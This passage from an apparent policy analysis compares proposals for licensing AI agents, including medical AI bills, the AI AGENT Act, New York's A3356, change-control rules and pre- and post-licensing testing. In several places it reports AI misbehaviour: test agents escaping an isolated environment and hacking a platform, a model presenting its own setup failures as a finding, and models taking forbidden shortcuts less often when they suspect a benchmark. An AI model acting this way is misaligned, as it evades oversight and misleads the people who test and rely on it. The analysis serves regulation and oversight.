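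An AI system could therefore treat patients until July 30 based only on the company's word. Deadlines protect applicants from an agency that stalls, but this one would let a shortage of state employees lower the standard for patients. A legislature could put pressure on the agency in other ways, such as refunding the application fee when a decision is late.

#### Insurance, the bond and the two-thirds vote

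A company would need malpractice insurance comparable to that of human specialists and suited to the number of patients it treats. The bill gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example. The company would also have to post a bond of at least $50,000 for claims and failures that the insurance does not cover, and the state could seize the bond to carry out the company's wind-down plan. That minimum, which Minnesota also sets for debt collection agencies, would cover little if one fault injured hundreds of patients.

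In return, companies would get some protections. Health insurers could not refuse to cover a service solely because a licensed AI company provided it. Companies with provisional licenses that substantially followed the act would also have their damages capped for harms such as pain and suffering, except in cases of gross negligence, recklessness or willful misconduct. A company with a provisional license would have to warn patients about the cap before a fully autonomous system treated them.

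The director of the state's licensing division would make most decisions, with advice from a nine-member board. But any general rule that materially restricted what licensed companies may do, or made it materially harder to enter the market, would need a two-thirds vote of the board. The director would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. Four board members would be licensed clinicians, one would represent the public, and four would be experts in fields such as AI, health technology or patient safety. The clinicians and the public member could not pass a restriction by themselves, because it would need six votes.

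The vote is meant to stop doctors from using safety rules to protect their own business, a reasonable worry about any licensing board. But it would also make it harder to respond to a danger that appeared in several companies' products at once. The bill has no similar requirement for loosening a rule. Without the vote, the director could still fine a single company or restrict, suspend or revoke its license.

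The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organization of state legislators that circulates model bills, posted a nearly identical text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, as a member's draft. The draft becomes official ALEC policy only if a task force and then the legislators on ALEC's board approve it. In a web summary, the Cicero Institute urges states to license medical AI instead of banning it but names no state that has introduced the bill.

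### Registering agents that shop and book for consumers

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly about competition. An online store makes money from ads and impulse purchases, so it has reason to block shopping agents that ignore both, or to admit only its own. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes independent agents as a possible "computational counterweight" to the power of platforms. The bill would require large platforms to let customers' agents in. But an agent that can use someone's email and credit cards can do a lot of damage, so the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) argues that it must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner," meaning it must put the user's interests first. Companies that offer agents would have to register and accept such duties in exchange for guaranteed access.

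The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June 29 discussion draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, would cover platforms with more than 50 million US customers in a month. The provider of an agent for use on these platforms would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent could use the access that the bill guarantees. A person who runs an agent only for personal use would also count as a provider.

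The press release *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a planned registry of "trusted, secure AI agents." Under the draft, however, providers would register rather than agents, and the FTC could let them do so by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. It is unclear from the draft whether a provider's agents could operate during that time. If so, they might run for up to six months before anyone checked the provider's claims.

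Providers could also seek certification from an independent body, and a certified provider would be presumed to be meeting its duties. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but it could still get all of it from the industry, for example from three providers that each paid a third.

Each agent would have to protect its user's data, follow the user's instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep records in real time. It could not use the data for advertising, and users could not waive these protections. If an agent broke the rules, the FTC could deregister its provider, which would end guaranteed access for all the provider's agents. The draft is inconsistent about when the FTC could deregister a provider. One clause allows it if any of the provider's agents has violated a duty, while another attributes violations to the provider when they form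 a pattern. For fines, each affected user would count as a separate violation.

This is not strictly a license, because a platform could still admit an unregistered agent, though the agent would lose its right to enter. CyberScoop reported that the FTC could remove violators from its list but could not bar platforms from working with them. The draft also does not require a provider to register again when it changes an agent.

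Warner introduced the formal version, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), as S. 5051 on July 21, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Like H.R. 238, it will lapse in January if Congress does not pass it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), S. 5051 includes registration, optional certification and duties that users cannot waive. It does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If an agent asked to "book a good hotel in New York" picks one far more expensive than the user expected, the user, the provider, the platform or the hotel could bear the loss.

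On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Warner cited the incident in support of the bill. A register of companies that offer agents to consumers would have done little to prevent it, because the agents were still in testing.

### One license law for every trade

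New York Assembly bill A3356, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*, would license high-risk AI in every field through one state office. Insurance regulators and medical boards each oversee only part of the market, and some products fall outside every regulator's authority, as chatbots that recommend insurance policies may already do. A single office could cover those products and hire technical experts whom a board for one trade could not afford.

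The bill covers a wide range of software. High-risk systems include those that influence health care, affect financial systems or help government agencies make decisions. Storing patient records is enough to make a system high-risk, so ordinary hospital software might need a license if it had enough AI in it. The license would go to the "operator," the bill's term for whoever distributes a system and controls its development, often the developer. For publicly available code, the operator would be the platform that hosts it.

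Under the New York bill, a company would need a license for its first high-risk system and a supplemental license, on the same terms, for each one it developed later. Of all these proposals, this comes closest to licensing AI systems individually. But the bill does not require a system to pass a test before it is licensed. The application would list the company's details, its officers, the members of its ethics board and the system's known uses. The secretary of state could refuse a license if the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" did not inspire confidence, but judging the applicant does not show whether the software works.

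Most of the scrutiny would come later. The secretary would periodically review each system's source code and results, and could issue binding recommendations. Each company would also need an ethics board of at least five people from outside its management. The board would have to report every year on "all possible use cases" of each system, including unlikely ones, though nobody could list them all for a general-purpose model.

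The bill has the most detailed rules for changes:

- A modification that alters how the system makes decisions, or an upgrade that adds functions, would need the secretary's written consent. If the secretary did not respond within 30 business days, or 60 with an extension, the change would count as approved.
- A rewrite that effectively produced a new version would get the same examination as a new application. This could take 180 business days, or more than eight months, and the secretary could extend it by up to 180 days.
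- Minor updates would need no consent.

These categories overlap. The bill's definition of an update includes any change intended to increase the system's "functionality," which could also describe an upgrade. The rules also apply to source code, so it is unclear how they would treat replacing the underlying model or editing its written instructions. If replacing a model counted as a rewrite, the review could take most of a year. Many companies in Marshall's survey replace models so often that they might spend much of their time waiting for approval.

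The secretary could suspend a license for up to 30 days without a hearing if there was a substantial risk of public harm, and could revoke it after a hearing. Civil penalties could reach the amount the violator gained or the damage caused, whichever was greater. Someone who deliberately let a high-risk system's code spread beyond anyone's control would commit a felony.

### Registration and certification without a license

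Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, starts from what courts need when an agent causes harm: a person to hold responsible, a way to trace what happened and money to pay the victim. Werbach would provide these through registration. The basic tier only gives each agent an identifier, but two higher tiers go further:

- Standard registration gives an agent a defined legal status, with legal protections that encourage people to register voluntarily.
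- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which a program on a blockchain would hold, and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes in a form that both people and software can read.

Werbach proposes limited liability as an incentive for owners to register their agents. Courts could remove that protection in cases of abuse, as they can when someone misuses a corporation. Registry information would also help insurers price coverage for agents, so the system could sustain itself without a government mandate. But the owners of the riskiest agents might never register. Limited liability can also leave victims with less to collect, so the size of the bond would matter a great deal.

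Under a proposal in Delaware, an AI agent would direct each "artificial intelligence company" in place of a human manager, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. The company could own property and go to court, but could operate only inside a regulatory sandbox. One person or organization would have to keep it adequately funded, and could lose limited liability by failing to do so or by using the company for fraud. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that giving an agent a legal identity creates "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. If each company existed to run one agent, a state that licensed the company would in effect license the agent too.

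*Delegation Rights* uses an economic model to explain why certification might work better than letting platforms or users decide which agents to allow. Suppose a user and an agent company spend money adapting an agent to a travel site. If the site can refuse any agent, it can wait until they have spent the money and then demand a share of the benefit. The user and the company expect this, so they invest too little. If users can send any agent they like, the company invests more, but it still spends too little on safety because other people bear part of the harm.

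Certification would make access depend on risk. The site could refuse an uncertified agent, but it could not turn away a certified one merely for being automated. The paper's simulations show that this can reduce the losses from both problems, but because the simulations use assumed numbers, they do not show how large the benefit would be on a real platform.

The paper proposes certifying agents for particular tasks, with stricter standards for actions that are irreversible or that affect other people. An agent would have to keep reliable logs, use only the data it needs and stop when the user withdraws permission. Platforms understand their own systems best but may want to exclude competitors, and a government agency may update its standards too slowly. The paper therefore favors independent auditors under public oversight when a platform competes with the agents it would judge. The auditors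 would be liable for grossly negligent reviews. A platform could suspend a certified agent in an emergency, but only for a limited time and with recorded reasons. The agent's provider could fix the problem, appeal or apply for recertification.

### The terms side by side

| Proposal | Who holds the license or registration | What it covers | Test | Rule for changes | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
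| Bressman and colleagues | The developer | A base model, for listed tasks and patients | Board-style exam and supervised pilot | Yearly retest | Probation, required patches, suspension or revocation; public database |
| Cicero Institute | A company that provides AI care | Services within a class and autonomy level | Human-performance benchmarks, usually after two provisional years | Services must stay within filed specifications; yearly performance reports | Fines, probation, restrictions, suspension or revocation |
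| AI AGENT Act draft | The agent's provider | Guaranteed access to large platforms | Self-attestation, then an evaluation within 180 days | No new registration required | Deregistration; fines counted per affected user |
| New York A3356 | Whoever distributes the system and controls its development | One high-risk system per license | Review of the application and the applicant's character | Consent for modifications and upgrades; full review of rewrites | Suspension, revocation, civil penalties and criminal charges |
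| Werbach | Registration attaches to the agent | Legal identity, plus protections at higher tiers | No exam; a bond at the top tier | A registry that can change over time | Loss of limited liability; claims on the bond |
| *Delegation Rights* | Certification attaches to the agent | Access to a user's account for particular tasks | Audit against published requirements | Standards change as new risks appear | Suspension or loss of guaranteed access |

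## Defining what the license covers when the agent changes

A license for an AI agent has to identify the agent well enough for an inspector to tell whether the one in use is the one the authority approved. A stockbroker is still the same person after a training course or a change of employer, but an operator can keep an agent's name while replacing its model overnight, rewriting its instructions and starting a thousand copies. New York's A3356 ties its rules for changes to source code, which leaves most of these cases unclear.

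### Why agents are hard to count

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an invented case set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in the chain had used a defense contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and the log lists a version of the assistant that nobody admits to running.

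Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification to mean linking each action to the person or company behind it. "Thick" identification sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the right one. They think the law will need both, because the people behind an agent often cannot predict or watch everything it does. They compare agents to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If a court blames Anna whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty.

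Thick identification is hard for several reasons. Agents split into swarms, work with other companies' models, and may exist for only a few minutes. A copy of an agent may include only its weights, or also its instructions and its conversation so far. An agent's parts can change one at a time until nothing original is left. An observer also has to infer the agent's goals mostly from its behavior.

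A licensing authority needs thin identification. As Arbel and colleagues point out, customers must be able to trace an agent to a licensed provider, and the government must be able to trace an unlicensed agent to its maker. But the authority can avoid most of the thick problem, because it tests how well software does a job and doesn't need to know the software's goals. It can check whether the test results still apply to the agent now in use. One test then covers a thousand identical copies, but two agents with the same goals may need separate tests if their spending limits differ.

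Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AIs, that would attach a digital certificate to every official act. A state could adopt the certificate without creating this kind of company. Each call or payment by a licensed agent would then carry a code linking it to the license.

### A collection agent and its manifest

Suppose Minnesota began to license AI collection agents, and a collection agency applied for one that phones people about unpaid medical bills. The agency rents the language model from a developer and reaches it over the internet, so it never holds the weights. With its application it files a manifest, a written list of the parts of the configuration and their versions:

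| Part | Entry in the manifest |
|---|---|
| Model | The developer's version of September 15, 2026, with automatic updates turned off |
| Speech | Speech recognition 4.1 and synthetic voice 2.3, English only |
| Instructions | Prompt 31, with its fingerprint |
| Tools | Account lookup; transfer to an employee; text message with a link to the agency's payment page |
| Memory | None between calls |
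| Data sources | The hospital's account file, updated nightly; a list of people who have asked for no more calls |
| Permissions | May offer payment plans of up to 12 months; may not reduce a debt; up to 400 copies at once |
| Safeguards | A block on calls outside set hours; an identity check before the agent mentions the debt; a separate program that ends the call if the agent threatens arrest |
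| Scope of practice | Medical debts under $5,000 owed by people in Minnesota |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. An inspector could compare the fingerprint in last Tuesday's call log with the one in the manifest. The agency cannot fingerprint a model it rents, so it has to rely on the developer's version name. If the developer changed the model without renaming it, the manifest would still look correct. As a partial check, the agency could run the same practice calls every morning and look for changes in the answers.

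The manifest contains little about the agent's internal design. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The same approach makes sense for a license, because a debtor has more at stake in whether the agent can charge a bank card than in which software framework the agency used.

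### Five things the license could attach to

| The license attaches to | The agent stays the same as long as | What escapes the license | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The model file is identical | New instructions, tools and permissions | Few files to examine, but one update ends many licenses |
| The full configuration | Every part in the manifest is identical | Changes in the agent's surroundings | A new approval for every edit |
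| A running copy | That copy keeps running | Work moved to a newly started copy | A file and a fee for each copy |
| The job | It does the same work for the same operator | A worse model in the same job | Very little, since nobody checks the software |
| The process for changes | The operator follows an approved procedure | A weak procedure, or one that exists only on paper | Skilled auditors and extensive records |

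If the license covered only the weights, the agency could add an instruction to mention the debtor's employer without affecting the license. Nannini and colleagues explain that EU law avoids this gap. When an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the law regulates the model and the agent separately and gives each provider its own duties.

A license for the full configuration would catch the new line, but it would also discourage repairs. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) described this problem in medicine in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*. The FDA had so far authorized only "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use, and a changed one would probably need another review. Makers had reasons not to update, since a review costs money and may take a long time, and asking for one suggests that the current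 version has a flaw. A collection agency might leave a known fault alone for the same reasons.

Even a frozen agent can start to behave differently when a system it depends on changes. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one company's program scores patients' risk before surgery and another company's alarm uses the score to decide when to alert the ward. An update to the program could make the alarm less reliable, even though nobody had changed the alarm itself. The collection agent also depends on the hospital's account file. If the hospital changed how it marks disputed bills, the agent might start calling people who dispute their debts.

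Licensing each running copy would require an operator with 10,000 copies to file 10,000 nearly identical forms, which would provide little information. Copies do matter for tracing complaints, so the call log should record which copy made each call.

If the license covered only the job, the agency could pass the test with an expensive model and then rent a cheaper one. Licensing the process for changing the agent would prevent that if the process included good tests. But this comes close to licensing the operator, and it favors large firms. A small agency might buy a procedure from a consultant and never follow it.

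A combination works better than any of these alone. The license could cover a filed configuration used for a stated job and include a procedure for changing it, while the log records copies. The authority then has to define a material change, meaning one large enough to require notice, a new test or a new license.

### Six changes to the collection agent

In the spring, the developer announces a new version of its model and a date for retiring the old one. Almost anything about the agent's conduct may change, even though the agency has done nothing. The new version may follow instructions more closely or handle a crying debtor worse. The old test results are no longer good evidence of how the agent behaves, and the agency cannot keep the old version after the retirement date.

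The agency also rewords the prompt. One edit corrects the spelling of the hospital's name, and another replaces "offer a payment plan" with "do not accept a first refusal." An edit matters if it changes how the agent treats debtors, which the agency can check by rerunning its practice calls. A rule based on the number of words changed or on changes to the code would not distinguish these two edits, because both change only a few words and neither touches the code.

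Next, the agency adds a payment tool. Until now the agent has sent a link, and the debtor has typed in the amount and the card number. With the new tool, the agent charges the card during the call. It could charge the wrong amount, charge twice, or treat "I suppose so" as consent. None of these mistakes was possible before, so the original test cannot have covered them.

The agency then gives the agent a memory of earlier calls. This can help debtors, who no longer have to explain a job loss every month. But the agent might also learn that one debtor pays after a mention of family and bring up family every time. The memory changes the agent daily, even when the agency edits nothing. Filing every new memory with the state would be pointless, so the manifest should instead record the rules for what the agent may store, for how long, and who can delete it. The test should use realistic memories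 from several months of calls, because testing the agent with an empty memory would show little about its later behavior.

In the fifth change, the agency wins a contract in Wisconsin. The software can stay the same, but the law is different. For example, states set different limits on how long a creditor may sue over an old debt, so a statement that is accurate in Minnesota may mislead someone in Wisconsin. A Minnesota license also cannot authorize work in another state. Wisconsin could accept Minnesota's test results for general conduct, such as identity checks, and test only what depends on its own law.

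Finally, the agency starts 10,000 more copies. Each call is as good or as bad as before, but there are far more of them. Suppose each copy makes 100 calls a day, one call in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, and one in 100 needs an employee:

| | 400 copies | 10,400 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a day | 40,000 | 1,040,000 |
| Serious errors a day | 40 | 1,040 |
| Transfers to employees a day | 400 | 10,400 |

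An agency with enough staff for 400 transfers would leave most of the 10,400 callers waiting, including some whom the agent transferred because it could not help them safely. Minnesota's bond for collection agencies is also capped at $100,000, however many calls an agency makes. The state would need to check the staffing and the money available for compensation, because it would learn little from testing the agent's conversation again.

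### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has the most developed system for changing AI products. A maker of medical devices can file a predetermined change control plan along with its application. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends that a plan contain:

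- a description of the specific changes the maker expects to make
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing each change, including what counts as a pass
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarize the FDA's examples. A plan could let a maker retrain a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, but not add a new kind of prediction. It could let a maker extend a skin-lesion tool to more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum standard, but not turn it into a product for patients. The plan should also state when the maker would return to an earlier version.

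If a change is outside the plan or fails its test, the maker will usually need to apply again. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA said that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded," and that the agency could seek to seize it or obtain a court order.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it clears). It also had to do no worse than the previous version across subgroups of patients.

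Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The FDA authorized the first plan only in the third quarter of 2023, so some makers had little time to prepare one. The researchers called the low number a possible "missed opportunity" and concluded that makers face barriers not yet identified.

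Without plans, most devices stay as they are. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, notes that makers generally lock their products after authorization. It adds that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture gradual declines in performance, because they are not reportable events. A state that relied only on complaints about its licensed agents would also miss gradual declines.

A plan would suit many of the collection agency's changes, such as adding a second language or a new voice. It would suit changes to the rented model less well, because the agency cannot describe in advance what the developer's next version will do differently. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, an FDA plan does not give blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement." A licensing authority could be more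 flexible and let the agency commit to tests instead of describing the change. The agency could then switch to the next version if it passed the same tests as the current one. But a new model may have new faults that the old tests do not cover.

Passing the old test can also be misleading when people work alongside the software. Gerke and colleagues discuss an FDA example in which a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to warn of decline 15 minutes earlier, with the same accuracy. Doctors might start to ignore alarms that sound long before anything seems wrong. A retest of the collection agent should therefore include the employees who take its transferred calls.

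### "Substantial modification" in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a company must complete a conformity assessment before it sells an AI system that the Act classifies as high-risk. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the company did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, that company becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties.

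Under the Act, changes a system undergoes as it keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The collection agent's memory would fit this approach, since the agency could file limits for the memory once and let its contents change within them.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including employment and access to essential services. For AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation, the rules apply from August 2, 2028, according to another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg. Arthur Cox's list does not include debt collection, so the rules might never cover an agent like this one, but they are still a useful model for a state.

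Schnurr shows how hard the definition is to apply, using a retailer whose software ranks job applicants. If the retailer also uses the software to choose employees for promotion and adds an analysis of applicants' videos, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other cases are less clear:

- The retailer retrains the software on the latest 12 months of applications.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings page.
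- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, and the accuracy of the predictions changes significantly.

Replacing the model in a hiring agent can affect who gets an interview. Under the EU AI Act, whether the new model counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to describe their plans broadly at the start. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about a planned change. A sentence such as "we may replace the model from time to time" may or may not be enough. A state that borrowed the EU definition should require the operator to name the expected change and the test for it, as the FDA does.

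Schnurr recommends guidance that sorts changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, or the arrangements for human oversight. Changes to human oversight are easy to overlook. If the collection agency halved the number of employees who take transferred calls, debtors would be less safe even though the software stayed the same.

Schnurr would generally leave routine updates outside the rule, but suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series that published the paper. Companies that update their software constantly would benefit from a narrow definition of a substantial update, which makes the periodic check more important. Schnurr also notes that, under existing EU guidance on product rules,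 a company does not have to repeat tests of anything the change did not affect. This would make a new license for the payment tool much cheaper, because the agency would not have to prove again that the agent respects calling hours.

The EU rule fits general-purpose assistants badly because they usually have no original assessment to compare a change against. Nannini and colleagues go further and conclude that high-risk agents whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A licensed agent would at least have its manifest and first test results for comparison.

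### Version logs in the Cicero bill

The Cicero Institute's model bill for AI medical care would require a licensed company to keep a "Clinical Logic Snapshot" of every version of the AI it uses with patients, including the weights, the decision logic and the written instructions. The company could not alter or delete a snapshot for two years. If a patient complained about a prescription, an auditor could load the version from that day and replay the decision.

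The bill exempts code that the company cannot access, and gives general-purpose language models from other companies as an example. The exemption is practical, since a company that rents a model cannot store its weights, but it leaves what is often the most important part of the agent out of the record. Once the model's developer retired it, an auditor would have the company's instructions but not the model they ran on.

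The exemption also favors companies that rent models. A company that ran an openly available model on its own computers would have to keep every version, while a competitor that rented one would not. A company could even move logic from its own software into an outside service and claim it no longer had access.

A better exemption would excuse the company only from storing the weights. The company would still have to record the model's exact version and settings, everything the agent received and produced, and the results of regular practice tests. The saved outputs matter because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so rerunning the model may not reproduce what the patient was told.

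The license could also require the operator to have a contract with the developer. In it, the developer could agree, for example, to announce changes in advance and to keep the old version available until the operator has tested the new one. The EU's AI Act already obliges companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Large developers might refuse such terms from a small collection agency, but they would find it harder to refuse if every licensed operator needed them.

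The Cicero bill does not require anyone to approve a new version. A company could change models, save a snapshot of the parts it controls and treat patients the same day. The state might learn of the change from the next annual performance report. The licensing director could then suspend the license if the data showed "model drift" or a decline in safety, but patients might already have received worse care.

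One clause could restrain the company earlier. The license covers an act only if it is consistent with the model's validated specifications, training data, intended use and performance "as submitted" to the state. A new model with different training data arguably falls outside the license until the company files new specifications, but the bill has no procedure for filing them and no deadline for a reply. The director could try to add a procedure by rule, but a rule that materially restricted what companies may do would need a two-thirds vote under the bill.

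### Log, notify and retest, or reapply

The FDA's system shows the value of setting tests before a change, and the EU's adds attention to the agent's purpose. The Cicero bill supplies a good record but too little control. A state could combine them in a rule with three levels:

- Log: the operator records a change that should not affect how the agent does its job, and runs its standard practice tests automatically.
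- Notify and retest: the operator tells the authority before making a change that could affect the agent's conduct or the human backup, and puts it into use only after passing the relevant tests.
- Reapply: the operator needs a new or amended license before the agent takes on new work, serves a new group of people, enters a new state, works more independently or gains a new power to cause serious harm.

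If the automatic tests after a logged change show a shift beyond a set limit, the operator has to give notice and have the agent retested, so the operator's own label for the change matters less. The collection agency might sincerely consider "do not accept a first refusal" a small wording improvement, but the practice calls would show the agent pressing people who had said no. The rarer the errors are, the more calls a retest needs.

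| Change to the collection agent | Level | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Notify and retest | Stays on the old version until the new one passes |
| The agency rewords the prompt | Log, unless the meaning or the test results change | Saves both versions and runs the practice calls |
| It adds a tool that charges cards | Reapply | Applies to amend the license and tests consent, amounts and refunds |
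| It adds memory between calls | Notify and retest | Files the memory rules and tests with several months of stored calls |
| It starts calling people in Wisconsin | Reapply | Applies to Wisconsin, using Minnesota's results where they are relevant |
| It adds 10,000 copies | Notify and retest | Shows that its staff and bond are sufficient and tests transfers at the higher volume |

Officials would then not need to look at most edits. An agency that changed its prompt every week and its model twice a year might make 50 log entries and send two notices.

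The rule needs an exception for urgent repairs. If the agent starts to threaten people with arrest, the agency should be able to fix the prompt immediately and notify the authority the next day. The exception should cover only changes that restrict the agent or restore an earlier version, since an operator could otherwise describe any new feature as a repair. If a developer withdraws a model without warning, the agency should stop the agent or have employees review its decisions until the replacement passes.

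The authority also has to guard against slow decline. If each new version may score up to one percentage point below the previous one, an agent that began at 98% could fall to 88% after ten updates without failing any comparison. Each version should therefore also meet the original minimum score, as Fibresolve's update did. Once a year, the authority could compare the current manifest with the first one and require a full test if little of the original remained.

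Many agents use the same few models, so one model update could send hundreds of operators to the authority in the same week. The authority could test the new model once on skills that every collection agent needs, such as describing a debt accurately, and publish the results. Each operator would then test only its own instructions, tools and safeguards with the new model.

An operator could still cheat by keeping an approved configuration for inspections and using another for real calls. To catch this, the authority would have to compare the manifest with fingerprints from randomly chosen live calls and ask the developer which model version had answered them. The operator would have to agree, as a condition of the license, to let the developer release those records.

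## Testing an agent before and after licensing

A test before licensing can show that an agent is unfit, but passing is much weaker evidence that the agent will do its job well. Agents often do better on tests than at work, and some behave differently when they recognize a test. Serious errors can also be too rare to appear in a test of a few hundred cases. The licensing authority therefore has to keep checking the agent's real decisions after granting the license, and check more of them whenever the model changes.

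### What a human exam takes for granted

An insurance adjuster's exam tests a sample of the candidate's knowledge, and examiners assume the rest of the candidate's competence. One question might be whether a policy covers a burst pipe. The exam doesn't need to test whether the candidate can tell apart two customers called Maria Lopez, will notice an extra zero on a repair bill, or will ask a colleague when a file makes no sense, because nearly everyone who can pass the exam can do these things.

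Passing a written exam doesn't show that a language model can do the job. The model may have read the textbooks, and even old exam questions, during training. It can explain the rules on claims perfectly and still pay the same claim twice. A written exam also leaves most of the agent untested, because an agent that collects medical debts could answer every question about debt law without looking up an account, checking a caller's identity or transferring a call.

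An exam is an easy way to reject an agent that gets the legal calling hours wrong, but it can only be the first step. Bressman and colleagues propose testing medical AI with exams and then a supervised pilot.

### Test scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own employees' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmarks (standardized tests for AI), so an agent could get a top exam score and still fall short at work.

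*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of testing in which the two best models' work met, on average, 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A knowledge exam probably wouldn't reveal this kind of mistake.

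Epoch's tasks include planning research and designing graphics, which are more open-ended than calling debtors, and the models did better on clearly defined tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An agent with a narrow job might therefore pass a test based on real work. But the test needs to include whole jobs. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) found that even benchmarks built from paid work use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. A collection call is often messier because a debtor may dispute the bill, ask for a supervisor and then offer to pay half.

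Good tests also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 real problems in open-source software, and a program grades the fixes. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers vetted the problems, with three checking each one, yet Epoch estimates that 5–10% still contain errors. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed." OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the test as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen some of the problems in training. By September 2026 the top score had reached 97%, and according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the company no longer runs the test on new models.

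METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI, asked four of the software's maintainers to review fixes that the automatic grader had marked correct. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. The review covered only 95 of the 500 problems, but it shows why an experienced collector should grade some of a collection agent's calls by hand.

In February 2026 Epoch improved the tools, test environment and limits it gave models on this benchmark, and scores rose significantly. A result therefore depends on the setup, which is another reason to test the finished agent. The authority would also need its own secret test cases and a steady supply of new ones. Published tests are a poor substitute. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists one of eight benchmarks that Epoch had recently reviewed as verified, three as flawed and four as lacking enough information for a verdict.

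### Agents that recognize a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one such test, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, describes similar behavior in Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

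Limited but worrying evidence suggests that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test than it would at work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment using a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

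Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

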